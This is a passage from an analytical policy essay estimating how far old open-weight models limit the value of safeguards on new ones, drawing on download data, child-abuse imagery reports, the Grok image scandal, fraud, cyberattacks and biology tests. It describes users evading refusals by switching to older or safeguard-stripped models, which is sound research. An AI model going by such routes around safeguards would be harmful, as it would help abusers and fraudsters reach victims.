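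American export law has so far mostly avoided restricting model weights that are already public. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule exempted any model its developer had already published. According to Gomes, the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being, and in May 2025 it began to withdraw the whole rule. More recently, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Washington was preparing to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist and that Beijing was considering limits on AI exports, including open-weight models. Such measures could reduce future releases but would not delete existing copies.

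Download sites could do more about old models by sharing the hashes of those that break their rules, as Wang and colleagues recommend. This would probably have caught many of the re-uploads from Civitai, because the archivists tracked them by the same hashes. But uploaders who expected the check could easily evade it. For example, Comfy-Org offers a second version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that stores the weights in a shorter format, and it makes much the same pictures but has a different hash. To catch such copies, sites would have to recognise a model by its behaviour or by patterns in its weights, which takes more work.

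Cloud companies know their customers' names and payment details, but generally do not know which model a customer has loaded onto a rented machine. A rule could require them to ask, or to check the identity of anyone renting enough chips to run a very large model. The US government proposed that cloud providers report certain foreign customers, but the proposal never took effect. Even a strict American rule would not cover providers in other countries, or state agencies and criminal groups with their own hardware.

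For small models, then, the assumption that release is permanent holds almost entirely. Once gpt-oss-20b is on the fraudster's laptop, no website, payment firm or cloud company can cut off his access, and the history of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that someone who lost his copy could soon find another. Takedowns mainly affect people who have no copy yet and little patience. They lower s, the share of blocked users who switch, among casual users but hardly change it among determined ones.

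The weights of a very large model cannot be recalled after release either, but running them takes a lot of memory. If the main cloud companies checked their customers, most individuals would find such a model slow or expensive to run, so it would limit the value of new safeguards less than if everyone who downloaded it could easily use it. That protection would shrink as memory got cheaper and compression improved.

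## How quickly old models fall out of use

Most people stop using an old model long before anyone tries to withdraw it, because a newer one works better or costs less. Displacement is the fall in an old model's share of use as newer models replace it. Fast displacement would seem to weaken the argument that old models limit the value of new safeguards. If nearly everyone has stopped using a model published in 2022, the remaining copies might not matter.

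The published figures seem to conflict. Public discussion of a model on Hugging Face lasts about six weeks on average, but of the 25 models that people and programs downloaded most from the site in the first seven months of 2026, thirteen dated from 2022 and none from 2026. Researchers have also measured how much text customers pay to process with old models and how often developers build new models from them, and these results conflict too. All of this evidence concerns ordinary developers, companies and hobbyists. None of it records what anyone wanted a model for, so it cannot show directly what fraudsters or hackers use.

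### Six weeks of discussion

Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, gathered data on 1,122,334 Hugging Face models from May 2022 to December 2024, including the comments and proposed edits users posted on the models' pages. Only 8.5% of the models had any comments or proposed edits. Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people.

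Even among models whose pages stayed active for at least 100 days, comments fell steeply during the first 50 days and then settled at a low level. The decline was most consistent for popular models, whose pages had more than 100 contributors, whereas popular open-source software usually keeps its community. Choksi and colleagues explain that programmers keep improving software, but developers rarely update a finished model because they would rather use the computing power to train a better one.

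Hugging Face's spring report on open-source AI (2026) also puts mean engagement at about six weeks, but the figure comes from Choksi and colleagues, so there is only one measurement. Likes seem to follow a similar pattern. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report, Qwen3.8-27B set a site record with more than 13,000 likes in its first month. Before three months had passed, it had just under 19,000, about two-thirds of them from the first month.

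Six weeks is probably an underestimate even of how long people discuss a model. The data end in December 2024, so a model released that November could show only a few weeks of activity, however long people went on discussing it. This cutoff affects many models, because developers released about 15 times as many in the last three months of the study as in the first three.

Choksi and colleagues also looked at where the discussion moved. One group of users, who share an interest in Apple's software for running models on its own chips, MLX, gather around each new release and then leave for the next. Many of their comments come from people who hit a technical problem while trying to run a model on their own computer. Someone who solves the problem can use the model for years without posting again, so a model may still be in use after discussion of it stops. The study found the same migration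 among people interested in image generation, role-playing and adult material. Most adult material is legal, but these users are the closest the study comes to the image abusers in the earlier examples, and their migration suggests that the abusers too would prefer new models if they had a free choice.

A few models kept their communities. To find them, Choksi and colleagues counted each model's distinct contributors every week and added up the weekly counts, so a small group that stayed could outrank a large one that soon left. The top ranks included OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-large-v2, the voice cloner XTTS-v2, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, and Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version before the one that Runway deleted. Several of these models do one specialised job, so a new chatbot doesn't replace them. A voice cloner could be useful to a telephone fraudster, so these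 exceptions may matter more than their small number suggests. Some of the communities relied on few people, though. One Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments on the Whisper page.

### Why models from 2022 lead the download list

Hugging Face published its download ranking on 14 August 2026. The AI Wire's summary of that report, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), gives the ages of the 25 leading models, one of which, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. That is more than seven million downloads a day, far too many to come from people who each wanted a copy. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman found that this model accounted for 9.1% of all downloads among the site's 3,000 most popular models in July 2026.

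all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is an embedding model. It turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, and software compares the lists to find texts with similar meanings. A company might use it to search its own documents. It cannot write a sentence, so it would be no use to a man who wants a fake e-mail from a bank. theCUBE Research explains that downloads gather on small, stable models like this one because companies have already built them into their systems. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%.

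Much of the downloading of old models is automatic. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its developers test it with OPT-125M, a small old model that hardly anyone uses for anything else, and each test can download the model without anyone requesting it. Longpre and colleagues therefore filter out downloads of models more than a year old. They add that a better or more efficient version is typically available well before a model reaches that age.

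The filter makes sense for measuring which developers are popular at a given time, but not for measuring how long people keep using old models, because it sets their use to zero after twelve months. Without the filter, the counts exaggerate how long old models stay in use.

A third approach is to leave out the kinds of model that cause most of the distortion. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main language models released since ChatGPT, excluding embedding models and image generators. Old models are still downloaded fairly often in this data. Six small models in the Qwen3 series, which Alibaba launched in April 2025, drew 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the tracked models of six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Mistral and Nvidia. The report also compared models with others of similar size and age, and found that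 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was doing roughly 17 to 20 times as well as its size class would suggest.

An old model family can lose share and still keep its users, as Meta's Llama did. Lambert and Brand counted 323.7 million Llama downloads up to September 2025 and 476 million up to March 2026, an increase of about 25 million a month, even though Meta had released few models in the previous year. Part of this increase may reflect a change of method, because the counts from August 2025 onwards include sudden spikes that the earlier ones filter out. But Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face, reports 227 million downloads of Meta's models in 2026 by mid-August, about 30 million a month, so demand had not collapsed. Llama lost share because Qwen grew much faster, with 153.6 million downloads in February 2026 alone.

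Later figures in *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), from the website The Stochastic Parrot, fit this account. The article reports 40.8 million downloads of Meta's language models in September 2026, including other people's copies, only 19% fewer than a year earlier. Meta's share fell to 4.6% because total downloads had nearly tripled. Software writes the site's articles, so these numbers are best treated as a rough check.

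These figures don't show how many people use the models. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) reports more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone. Lambert and Brand count fewer downloads for all Llama models combined over more than two years. The public data that Praas and colleagues used include repeated downloads by the same user, and the two teams treat sudden spikes in downloads differently.

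Download counts also leave out a great deal of use. A company can download a model from Hugging Face once, copy it to a thousand machines and never contact the site again. A person using LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, also needs to download each model only once.

### Paid use, where switching is easy

OpenRouter gives customers access to many companies' models through a single account and charges by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Because the customers are paying, its records reflect real use better than downloads do, and they show old models disappearing very quickly. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of the tokens that open-weight models processed on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in January 2026. By then, DeepSeek had 31.1% and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%.

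Llama's recorded share of zero may understate its use on OpenRouter, because the service gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten most used open models in each month. A developer whose customers are spread over many models can therefore be missing from the data. If the model in tenth place had 3% of the tokens, for example, four Llama models with 2% each would add up to 8% and still show as zero. The fall was certainly large, but it could have been several points less than 37.4.

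Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data. The service has a limited range of models and customers, and they judged that its figures favour models with no API elsewhere. Counting tokens also gives the most weight to the heaviest users, so a company running software agents overnight could outweigh thousands of people who each ask a few questions a day.

The most used models on the router are often not the ones people download most. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes adoption of newer Chinese developers such as Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot as "actually quite limited" at the start of 2026, with Qwen dominant instead. One likely reason is that these developers mostly publish very large models, which few people can run at home but anyone can rent by the token. Llama, in contrast, dropped out of the router's top ten while people still downloaded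 it tens of millions of times a month. Lambert and Brand say that all the available usage data are strongly correlated with downloads, which may be true of their main subject, the contest between Chinese and American developers, but is not true of Llama.

Router customers can usually change models by editing a name in a settings file, so the figures probably show the fastest rate at which old models are replaced. They can also overstate that rate, because use of an old model drops to zero when the companies behind the router stop offering it, even if customers still want it.

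### New models built from old ones

Developers who build on a model give it up more slowly. Lambert and Brand counted new derivatives, meaning fine-tuned versions and adapters published on Hugging Face. Meta's Llama models were the base for 44% of these in August 2024 and 11% in February 2026. From May 2025 onwards, Llama and Google's Gemma models each held a share of about a tenth, although both companies released few new models. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69%.

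A tenth of this activity is still a lot of work on old models. Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times the number for Llama, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. According to the report, people published 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. If the ratio between the two families had not changed since February, people also published about 30 new Llama derivatives a day, though this estimate is rough because the two sources define derivatives differently.

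These counts depend on uploaders naming the model they started from. Lambert and Brand leave out derivatives with five or fewer downloads, as well as copies that volunteers have only repackaged for home computers. They also miss private derivatives, so an old model that someone has stripped of its refusals would appear in the data only if that person uploaded it and it was downloaded more than five times. The counts don't measure whether anyone keeps using a derivative after downloading it.

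### A curve for the life of a model

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to describe this kind of adoption with a single formula. They took it from research on scientific papers, which typically collect citations quickly at first and more slowly later, and they put fine-tuned models in the place of citations:

c = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

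- c is the number of fine-tuned versions that people have published by t months after a model's release.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1.
- μ is immediacy. A lower value means that people take up the model sooner.
- σ is longevity. A higher value means that interest fades more slowly.
- λ is relative fitness, the model's overall appeal compared with others.
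- m is a scaling factor, which Bhandari and colleagues set to 1.

As time passes, Φ approaches 1 and the total approaches e^λ − 1, so relative fitness alone determines how many versions a model eventually has. Immediacy and longevity determine when those versions appear. For example, two hypothetical models with λ = 6 and μ = 1.39 would each have 19 fine-tuned versions after four months and about 402 eventually. After a year, the model with σ = 0.5 would have 370 versions, with only 32 still to come, while the model with σ = 1 would have 177, with 225 still to come.

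In both cases the curve flattens but never falls, because it counts every version published so far. Displacement affects its slope, which is the number of new versions each month. The curve's height matters more to somebody looking for an altered copy of an old model, because all 402 versions are still available unless people have deleted them, even if nobody has published a new one for a year.

Bhandari and colleagues report that the curve fits most models reasonably well, although many of those models have few fine-tuned versions to fit it to. Estimates of λ cluster around 1 or below, and a λ of 1 implies fewer than two fine-tuned versions ever. Just 52 of the 4,121 base models in their data accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned versions. For a minority of models, including some with sudden jumps in popularity, estimates of λ ran into the hundreds of thousands or millions, which would imply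 an impossible number of versions.

The formula also assumes that the flow of new versions eventually declines to zero, whatever the parameter values, so it cannot represent a model that people keep adapting at a steady rate. This assumption would be worth testing in a study of displacement.

Bhandari and colleagues' method for forecasting downloads failed badly in the one prominent case. From 20 days of data, they predicted that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, in the spring of 2025. Lambert and Brand counted 339 million downloads by March 2025 for all the models they track, and 1.15 billion a year later for all Chinese models combined. Early interest in a model is evidently a poor guide to later demand.

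### Models on private servers

The most direct evidence would come from checking which models machines are running. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* reports that Qwen has overtaken Llama as the most widely deployed self-hosted language model, meaning one that organisations run on computers they control. That agrees with the counts of downloads and derivatives. But "Qwen" covers everything from Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024, to Qwen 3.8 from August 2026, so the ranking doesn't show how old the deployed models are. The small Qwen3 models were still being downloaded heavily ten months after their launch, which suggests that a fair number of organisations run older versions. To establish how many do, a survey would have to record the exact version on each server and whether anyone still sends it requests. It would probably still miss laptops, which seldom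 accept connections from outside.

### Why a neglected model can still be a substitute

Comparing what the measures would record in two cases makes them easier to reconcile. In the first, the man with gpt-oss-20b on his laptop downloaded it in August 2025 and has used it every day since. In the second, a company's test server downloads a language model from 2022 every night and never prompts it.

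| Measure | Man who uses gpt-oss-20b every day | Server that fetches a 2022 model every night |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Nothing, unless he asks for help | Nothing |
| All downloads | One, in August 2025 | About 365 a year |
| Downloads within a year of release | One, in August 2025 | None since 2023 |
| Router tokens | Nothing | Nothing |
| New derivatives | Nothing, unless he publishes an altered copy | Nothing |

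A person who depends on an old model leaves almost no trace in the data, while an idle server adds hundreds of downloads a year. Discussion and router tokens mostly reflect people who are choosing a model afresh, and they move to new ones within weeks or months. Unfiltered downloads mostly reflect software that somebody set up long ago. Derivatives fall in between, because a developer who has learned to work with one model has some reason to stay with it. Roughly, new models displace old ones in months where switching takes no effort, and in years where people have built something around a model.

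Even if new models completely displaced old ones, the ceiling for determined users would rise little. Displacement raises u, the share of the harm that people do with new models. If the determined image abusers in the earlier example still made a tenth of their images with old models, the ceiling would be 18%, and if they all moved to new ones, it would be 20%. The ceiling depends far more on s, the share who would go back to an old model if a new one refused them. Counts of what people use while they have a free choice can't measure s.

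Hugging Face's staff made such a switch in 2026, after an AI agent broke into the company's systems. According to The AI Wire, they asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack code they had captured, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. They had a legitimate defensive purpose, and skills and hardware that most people lack. Still, a refusal was enough to make them change models, and their earlier habits would not have predicted the change.

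Choksi and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Meta required people to apply before downloading Llama 3 8B and rejected some applicants. The rejections led to long threads of complaints on the model's page, where other users pointed the applicants to copies uploaded elsewhere.

When an old model falls out of use, casual users can become less likely to switch to it. Hosting services may stop offering the model as it ages, and a beginner who asks for help on its page may get no reply. If this cut the share of casual image abusers who switch (s) from one in ten to one in twenty, the ceiling on the value of new controls for this group would rise from 91% to about 96%.

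But a blocked user can switch to the best model already released, rather than one from 2022, and that model may have come out only weeks before the control took effect. A control that began in December 2026 would leave GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 available. 凤凰网 reports that both solved 69% of the tasks in a recent software engineering test, against 70% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Both would count as old models from the control's first day, long before newer models had displaced them and made them hard to find.

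## Which harms old models are already good enough for

An old model limits the value of a new control only if it is good enough to cause the harm the control is meant to prevent. Models from 2022 and 2024 are clearly good enough to make still images of sexual abuse, and the most committed offenders use them. Old models are very probably good enough for scam messages and ordinary cyberattacks too, though there is much less evidence about which models criminals use. For biological weapons, the published test scores don't settle whether old models are good enough. Casual misusers need to be considered separately, because most of them seem to use whatever app is easiest, even when a free model on their own computer could do the same thing.

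### Child sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and has it removed. Its 2023 report, *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum in a month. Analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. Forum users overwhelmingly said they used a single open-source image generator. The charity withheld the generator's name, so readers can't tell from the report how old it was.

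*Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), by the American child-safety nonprofit Thorn, reports that offenders in dark web communities still relied most on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model that Runway later deleted from Hugging Face. Hobbyists had trained these versions further on adult pornography. Photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in Thorn's sample of such communities in June 2023, and about 1% in a later update. Over the same period, the share of AI images that looked like photographs rose from 66% to 82.8%. Offenders could therefore make realistic images with a two-year-old base model, although newer models may have produced some of the later images.

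Stable Diffusion's history is close to an experiment on new safeguards. Stability AI removed pornography from the training data for version 2.0, which it released in autumn 2022. The filter had some effect. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, one forum user said the newer version made sexual images of any kind much harder to produce. But version 1.5 was already out, and two years later Thorn found offenders still building on it. Some may have chosen it because it was widely used, since it was also the most popular image generator on Hugging Face in summer 2024. Either way, the safeguard on version 2.0 did very little to limit what these offenders could produce.

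An earlier safeguard on version 1.5 itself might not have worked much better. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* identified hundreds of known abuse images in its training data by matching digital fingerprints against child-protection databases. Thorn calls cleaning such data essential but thinks that alone would have had a limited effect, because hobbyists could still have trained the finished model on whatever they liked.

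By 2026 the most committed offenders hardly used hosted models. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems their "tool of choice", but doesn't name versions. Some of the forums it monitors ban members who try to make abuse images with cloud services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. A technical report by Europol (2026), the EU's police agency, describes a board with more than 165,000 registered accounts, though some people may have more than one. The board's rules forbid even asking about online generators.

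Forum members fear that a provider could identify them, so monitoring deters them from using hosted services, but they make the images elsewhere. In the formula for the ceiling, u now matters most for this group. If, hypothetically, 5% of the group's images came from hosted models, a perfect control on those models could prevent at most 5% of the harm, even if nobody switched to other models.

A rule that also covered new open-weight models would reach more of what these offenders do, because many of them switch to better models as they are released. *With AI, Illegal Forums Are Turning Photos of Children Into Abusive Content* (2025), an investigation by the Brazilian news outlet Núcleo, examined nearly 400 pages of forum material. The posts mentioned Flux, an image generator released by the German company Black Forest Labs in August 2024, more often than any other system. Europol lists Flux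 among the three most popular base models on the dark web, alongside Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its successor, Stable Diffusion XL. According to Europol, many people still use version 1.5, partly because it runs on less powerful computers.

All three count as old models for any rule made in late 2026. For still images, pS/pF is therefore probably close to one among dedicated offenders, and almost all of them would go back to an old model if a new one refused. This puts a very low ceiling on the value of new safety controls for this group.

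### Video, where models from 2024 fell short

The Internet Watch Foundation identified 13 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The first fully synthetic videos it found flickered and moved jerkily, and analysts could easily tell them from real footage. By the end of 2025, realistic motion was common.

Several companies released open-weight video models during 2025, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that these may have contributed to the rise. It cautions that the totals also depend on where the charity's analysts look and what the public reports. The analysts have the impression that people who used to make still images moved to video, and the charity's totals fit that impression. It assessed 15,036 AI-generated items as child sexual abuse across 2024 and 2025, 8,029 of them in 2025. Subtracting the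 videos leaves roughly 7,000 still images in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025.

If the new models did cause most of the increase, a rule on open-weight video models in January 2025 could have prevented much of it, because the models already available were poor substitutes. The same rule in December 2026 would leave offenders with every model released in between. More complicated videos, with several people in them, still had faults in early 2026, so a rule on new models might still slow improvement in those videos.

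### Sexual images of adults

The best count of models for making fake images of real adults comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. The tag is misleading, since one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

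Hawkins and colleagues judged the models' purpose from names, tags and descriptions, without generating any pictures. People may have used some of the models for harmless portraits. But 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were also tagged "sexy", and Civitai's rules against sexual images of real people gave uploaders a reason not to state a sexual purpose openly.

Relatively few people did the technical work. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, about half of which uploaded only one model, while a single account uploaded 975. Everyone else could download a finished model, so a blocked user needs less skill to switch, and the number of people able to train a model is a poor guide to s.

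Hawkins and colleagues also looked closely at variants of two model families on Civitai and Hugging Face:

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| First public release | 2022 | August 2024 |
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants made to depict a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Civitai downloads of those variants | 759,049 | 721,705 |

Flux variants of real people had nearly as many downloads on Civitai after under five months as Stable Diffusion variants had after more than two years. Of the variants of real people in both families, 96% depicted women. The sample includes only models with the family's name in their title, so it leaves out most of the 34,439 variants. "Stable Diffusion" also covers several versions, and the figures do not show how many people were using the 2022 version.

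The rush to Flux shows that people making these images prefer a better model when they can get one, but not that they need it. If Black Forest Labs had released Flux with a perfect safeguard against depicting real people, those who wanted to misuse it could have kept using Stable Diffusion, as many others were already doing. The safeguard would still have helped victims by keeping the images somewhat less realistic, a benefit that the formula leaves out.

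### What happened when Grok made it easy

Most people who might make a sexual image of a classmate or a stranger have never installed an image model and are not on a dark web forum. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 reported that someone had used an app to "undress" photographs of them. Investigators identified 11 boys as having made or shared the pictures. In a much larger wave of such abuse in South Korea in 2024, more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. Customers of an undressing service may not know or care which model it uses.

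An episode at the start of 2026 is the clearest evidence of how much convenience matters. Grok, xAI's chatbot, is built into the social network X. Around the end of December 2025, xAI added a feature that let anyone alter a photograph on X by typing a short request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to SpaceDaily.

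Since 2022, anyone with a suitable computer had been able to download a model for making sexual images. If those models had already satisfied the people who used Grok for this, Grok should not have set off such a surge. Presumably most of them had not thought it worth the effort until they only had to write a single sentence. Part of the appeal was probably also that Grok replied in public, often beneath the woman's own post, which gave the images an audience that a model on a laptop doesn't provide. The estimate covers images of widely varying severity, many of which showed people in swimwear rather than naked.

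xAI then added restrictions in stages, and researchers measured part of the effect:

- **25 December to 1 January.** In a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made on X, about half showed people in minimal clothing, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).
- **9 January.** xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app still made images for free.
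- **13 and 14 January.** AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, found that the share had fallen below 10%.
- **14 January.** X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.
- **19 January.** AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, as Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports.

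If the total number of images had stayed the same, a fall from 50% to under 10% would mean at least 80% fewer images of this kind on X. The total probably fell too once most users had to pay, which would make the reduction larger. It is hard to tell which restriction worked, because AI Forensics took its second measurement on the day of X's announcement and the day before. The payment requirement may have caused much of the reduction, along with any filters that X switched on before announcing them.

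Some of the abuse moved to Grok's own website and app, where people could still make images, including far more explicit ones than on X. AI Forensics' January samples don't show how many X users went there, because nobody had counted comparable conversations beforehand. They also don't show how many turned to an old open-weight model. Few people would have had much reason to do so while the same company offered a free way around its own restriction, a route that a stricter provider would have closed too.

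Other mainstream services suggest that this is possible. The Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, points out in *Grok'd* that large-scale abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana has been far less visible. ChatGPT filters unsafe requests before it makes an image, and Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content. Neither service posts its results on a social network, so abuse is harder to see. Still, both have enormous numbers of users, and a flood of abusive images from either would probably have surfaced somewhere.

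Filters have frustrated even some of the determined group. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation found users of the group's forums complaining that word filters on pornography websites blocked their requests. It expected them to switch quickly to downloadable models but did not count how many did. These users had already joined an abuse forum and could ask other members for help. A schoolboy whose request is refused has much less help available and a much weaker motive to look for it.

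For still images, the evidence therefore supports a much lower ceiling for determined abusers than for casual ones. The invented figure of 20% for determined abusers now looks too high, because they avoid hosted models anyway. The invented figure of 91% for casual abusers looks roughly plausible, as long as no other easy-to-use app replaces the one that adds a safeguard.

### Fraud and phishing

Writing a convincing fake message from a bank doesn't require a frontier model. A fraudster can run gpt-oss-20b, an older model, on a laptop, and it can write fluent business prose. If it refuses, the fraudster can switch to a copy with the safeguards removed. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that people published hundreds of such variants of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models within months of their release. Casper's late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*,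 puts the number of models on Hugging Face with safeguards removed at about 7,000 across all developers.

Casper's figure comes from searching the site for two words that uploaders use to advertise missing safeguards. It will include near-duplicates and models too small to be useful, and miss models that uploaders labeled differently. It also counts only files, so it doesn't measure how many people use them or why. Many users want a model that will write violent fiction or discuss drugs frankly. The exact number hardly matters for fraud, though, because a fraudster needs only one model that works.

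Evidence of which models fraudsters use is much harder to find than similar evidence about abuse images. Members of abuse forums discuss their models at length, and image files sometimes contain a record of the software that made them, but scam e-mails normally don't. The claim that old models are good enough for fraud is therefore based mostly on the capabilities that fraud requires.

In bulk fraud, sending more messages can make up for less convincing ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model's e-mail fools 10 of every 10,000 recipients and an old model's fools 8. Measured per message, pS/pF is 0.8, and if nine in ten blocked fraudsters switch to the old model, the ceiling is 28% when u is 1. But a fraudster using the old model can send 12,500 messages and still find 10 victims, so pS/pF measured per campaign is 1 and the ceiling falls to 10%. Running a small model on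 their own machine also costs a fraudster little more than electricity, while the provider of a hosted model may charge for every message and close their account.

To send the extra 2,500 messages, the fraudster needs more addresses, and mail services are more likely to notice and block a larger campaign. He also needs bank accounts to receive the money. Further effort against bulk fraud would probably do the most good at these points, since none of them depends on which model wrote the text.

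Long frauds may depend more on a model's ability. In a romance or investment scam, the criminal keeps up a conversation for weeks, and one bad mistake can end it. If a new model makes such a mistake in 0.2% of its messages and an old one in 1%, the new model gets through 100 messages without a mistake 82% of the time (0.998^100) and the old one 37% of the time (0.99^100). If nine in ten criminals blocked from the new model again switch to the old one, the block prevents at most about 60% of the frauds that would have succeeded. It is unknown whether real models differ by that much, and a human fraudster who checks each message before sending it could remove much of the difference.

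Casual fraudsters are harder to picture than casual image abusers, because fraud takes some organisation even without AI. But some people presumably try it on impulse, for example by asking a chatbot for a false invoice or a fake doctor's letter, and a refusal could stop a fair number of them. Fraud has had no equivalent of the Grok episode, in which researchers could watch misuse rise and fall as a provider changed its rules.

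### Ordinary cyberattacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop, the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to hosted models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

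That last finding suggests that most of these attackers did not need the strongest model available. A network that has gone a year without updates has known weaknesses, and a program of modest ability can try them one after another. As with bulk fraud, attackers can make up for less skill by trying more targets. An attacker who succeeds against 1% of targets breaks into 10 organisations by trying 1,000. With an old model that succeeds half as often, the attacker has to try 2,000, which adds little work if the software runs overnight.

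Attackers can make up for a weak model by trying more targets only if they don't care which victim they hit. Somebody who wants to break into a particular hospital gains nothing by attacking a different one, so what matters is the model's chance of success against that hospital's network. If the network is well defended, the attack may require the most advanced cyber abilities, and the ceiling on the value of new safety controls can be much higher.

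The centre's report gives the type of model but not its age, so "cheap open models" could mean models from 2025 or ones released the month before. The marked rise came only in the autumn of 2026, which gives some reason to suspect newer models, since attackers could have started earlier if models from 2025 had been sufficient on their own. But the delay could be explained equally well by better tools for running the models, or by criminals taking time to realise the models were useful.

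Some attackers bought access to a hosted model through a reseller, even though they could have downloaded an open model for free. They must have found the hosted model better or more convenient, or lacked the hardware to run a large model themselves. A provider can still hinder these attackers somewhat by checking identities and closing resold accounts. How much this helps depends on what the attackers do next, and an obvious choice is to switch to the open models their competitors already use.

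### Biology

Someone who gets an answer about a pathogen from a model, as CivAI did about poliovirus, still has to do all the laboratory work. An old model is good enough for this harm only if it makes someone more likely to complete that work.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested the model with questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, which scientists tend to learn at the bench. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models on the test, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

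Accounts differ on what OpenAI concluded about gpt-oss. The *Taxonomy* paper says the company found that the release could add new biological risk. Petropoulos and colleagues say it found gpt-oss no more dangerous than existing models. A small increase in risk over existing open models would be roughly consistent with both accounts.

Scores on this test don't measure success in the laboratory. If they did, pS/pF would have been very close to one in the summer of 2025, and restrictions on the closed model would have achieved almost nothing against determined users. A novice using a model that answers nearly as well as an expert may still ask the wrong question, misread a correct answer or lack the manual skill to act on it. Any of these problems could make two models with equal scores equally useless to the novice, or make the one that explains things more patiently considerably more helpful.

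A human uplift trial would provide more relevant evidence. It is one of the three main methods for assessing this risk, along with automated tests and probing by experts. Researchers give some novices a model and others only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare how many in each group finish a harmless task that needs skills similar to those a harmful one would. To show whether old models are good enough, a trial would need a third group that uses an old model.

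Suppose that three groups of 1,000 novices attempt the same task, and that 20 succeed with the internet alone, 30 with an old model and 60 with a new one. If everyone whom the new model refused switched to the old one, even a perfect control on the new model would only cut successes from 60 to 30, or by half. But 20 of the 60 would have succeeded without any AI, so the new model added 40 successes, and the control would prevent 30 of those. A trial that compared only the new model with the internet would find the 40 added successes but would not show that the old model would have added 10 of them anyway.

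A low score would not show that a model, whether old or new, is safe either. In February 2026 David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Someone may find a way of questioning gpt-oss that reveals more than OpenAI's testers found.

Casual misusers matter less for biological harm than for any other kind, because hardly anyone assembles a pathogen on impulse. The most capable misusers are trained people with money and laboratories. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. That statement is not a finding that the model would help, but it suggests that a test comparing models from mid-2025 may understate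 what newer ones offer experts.

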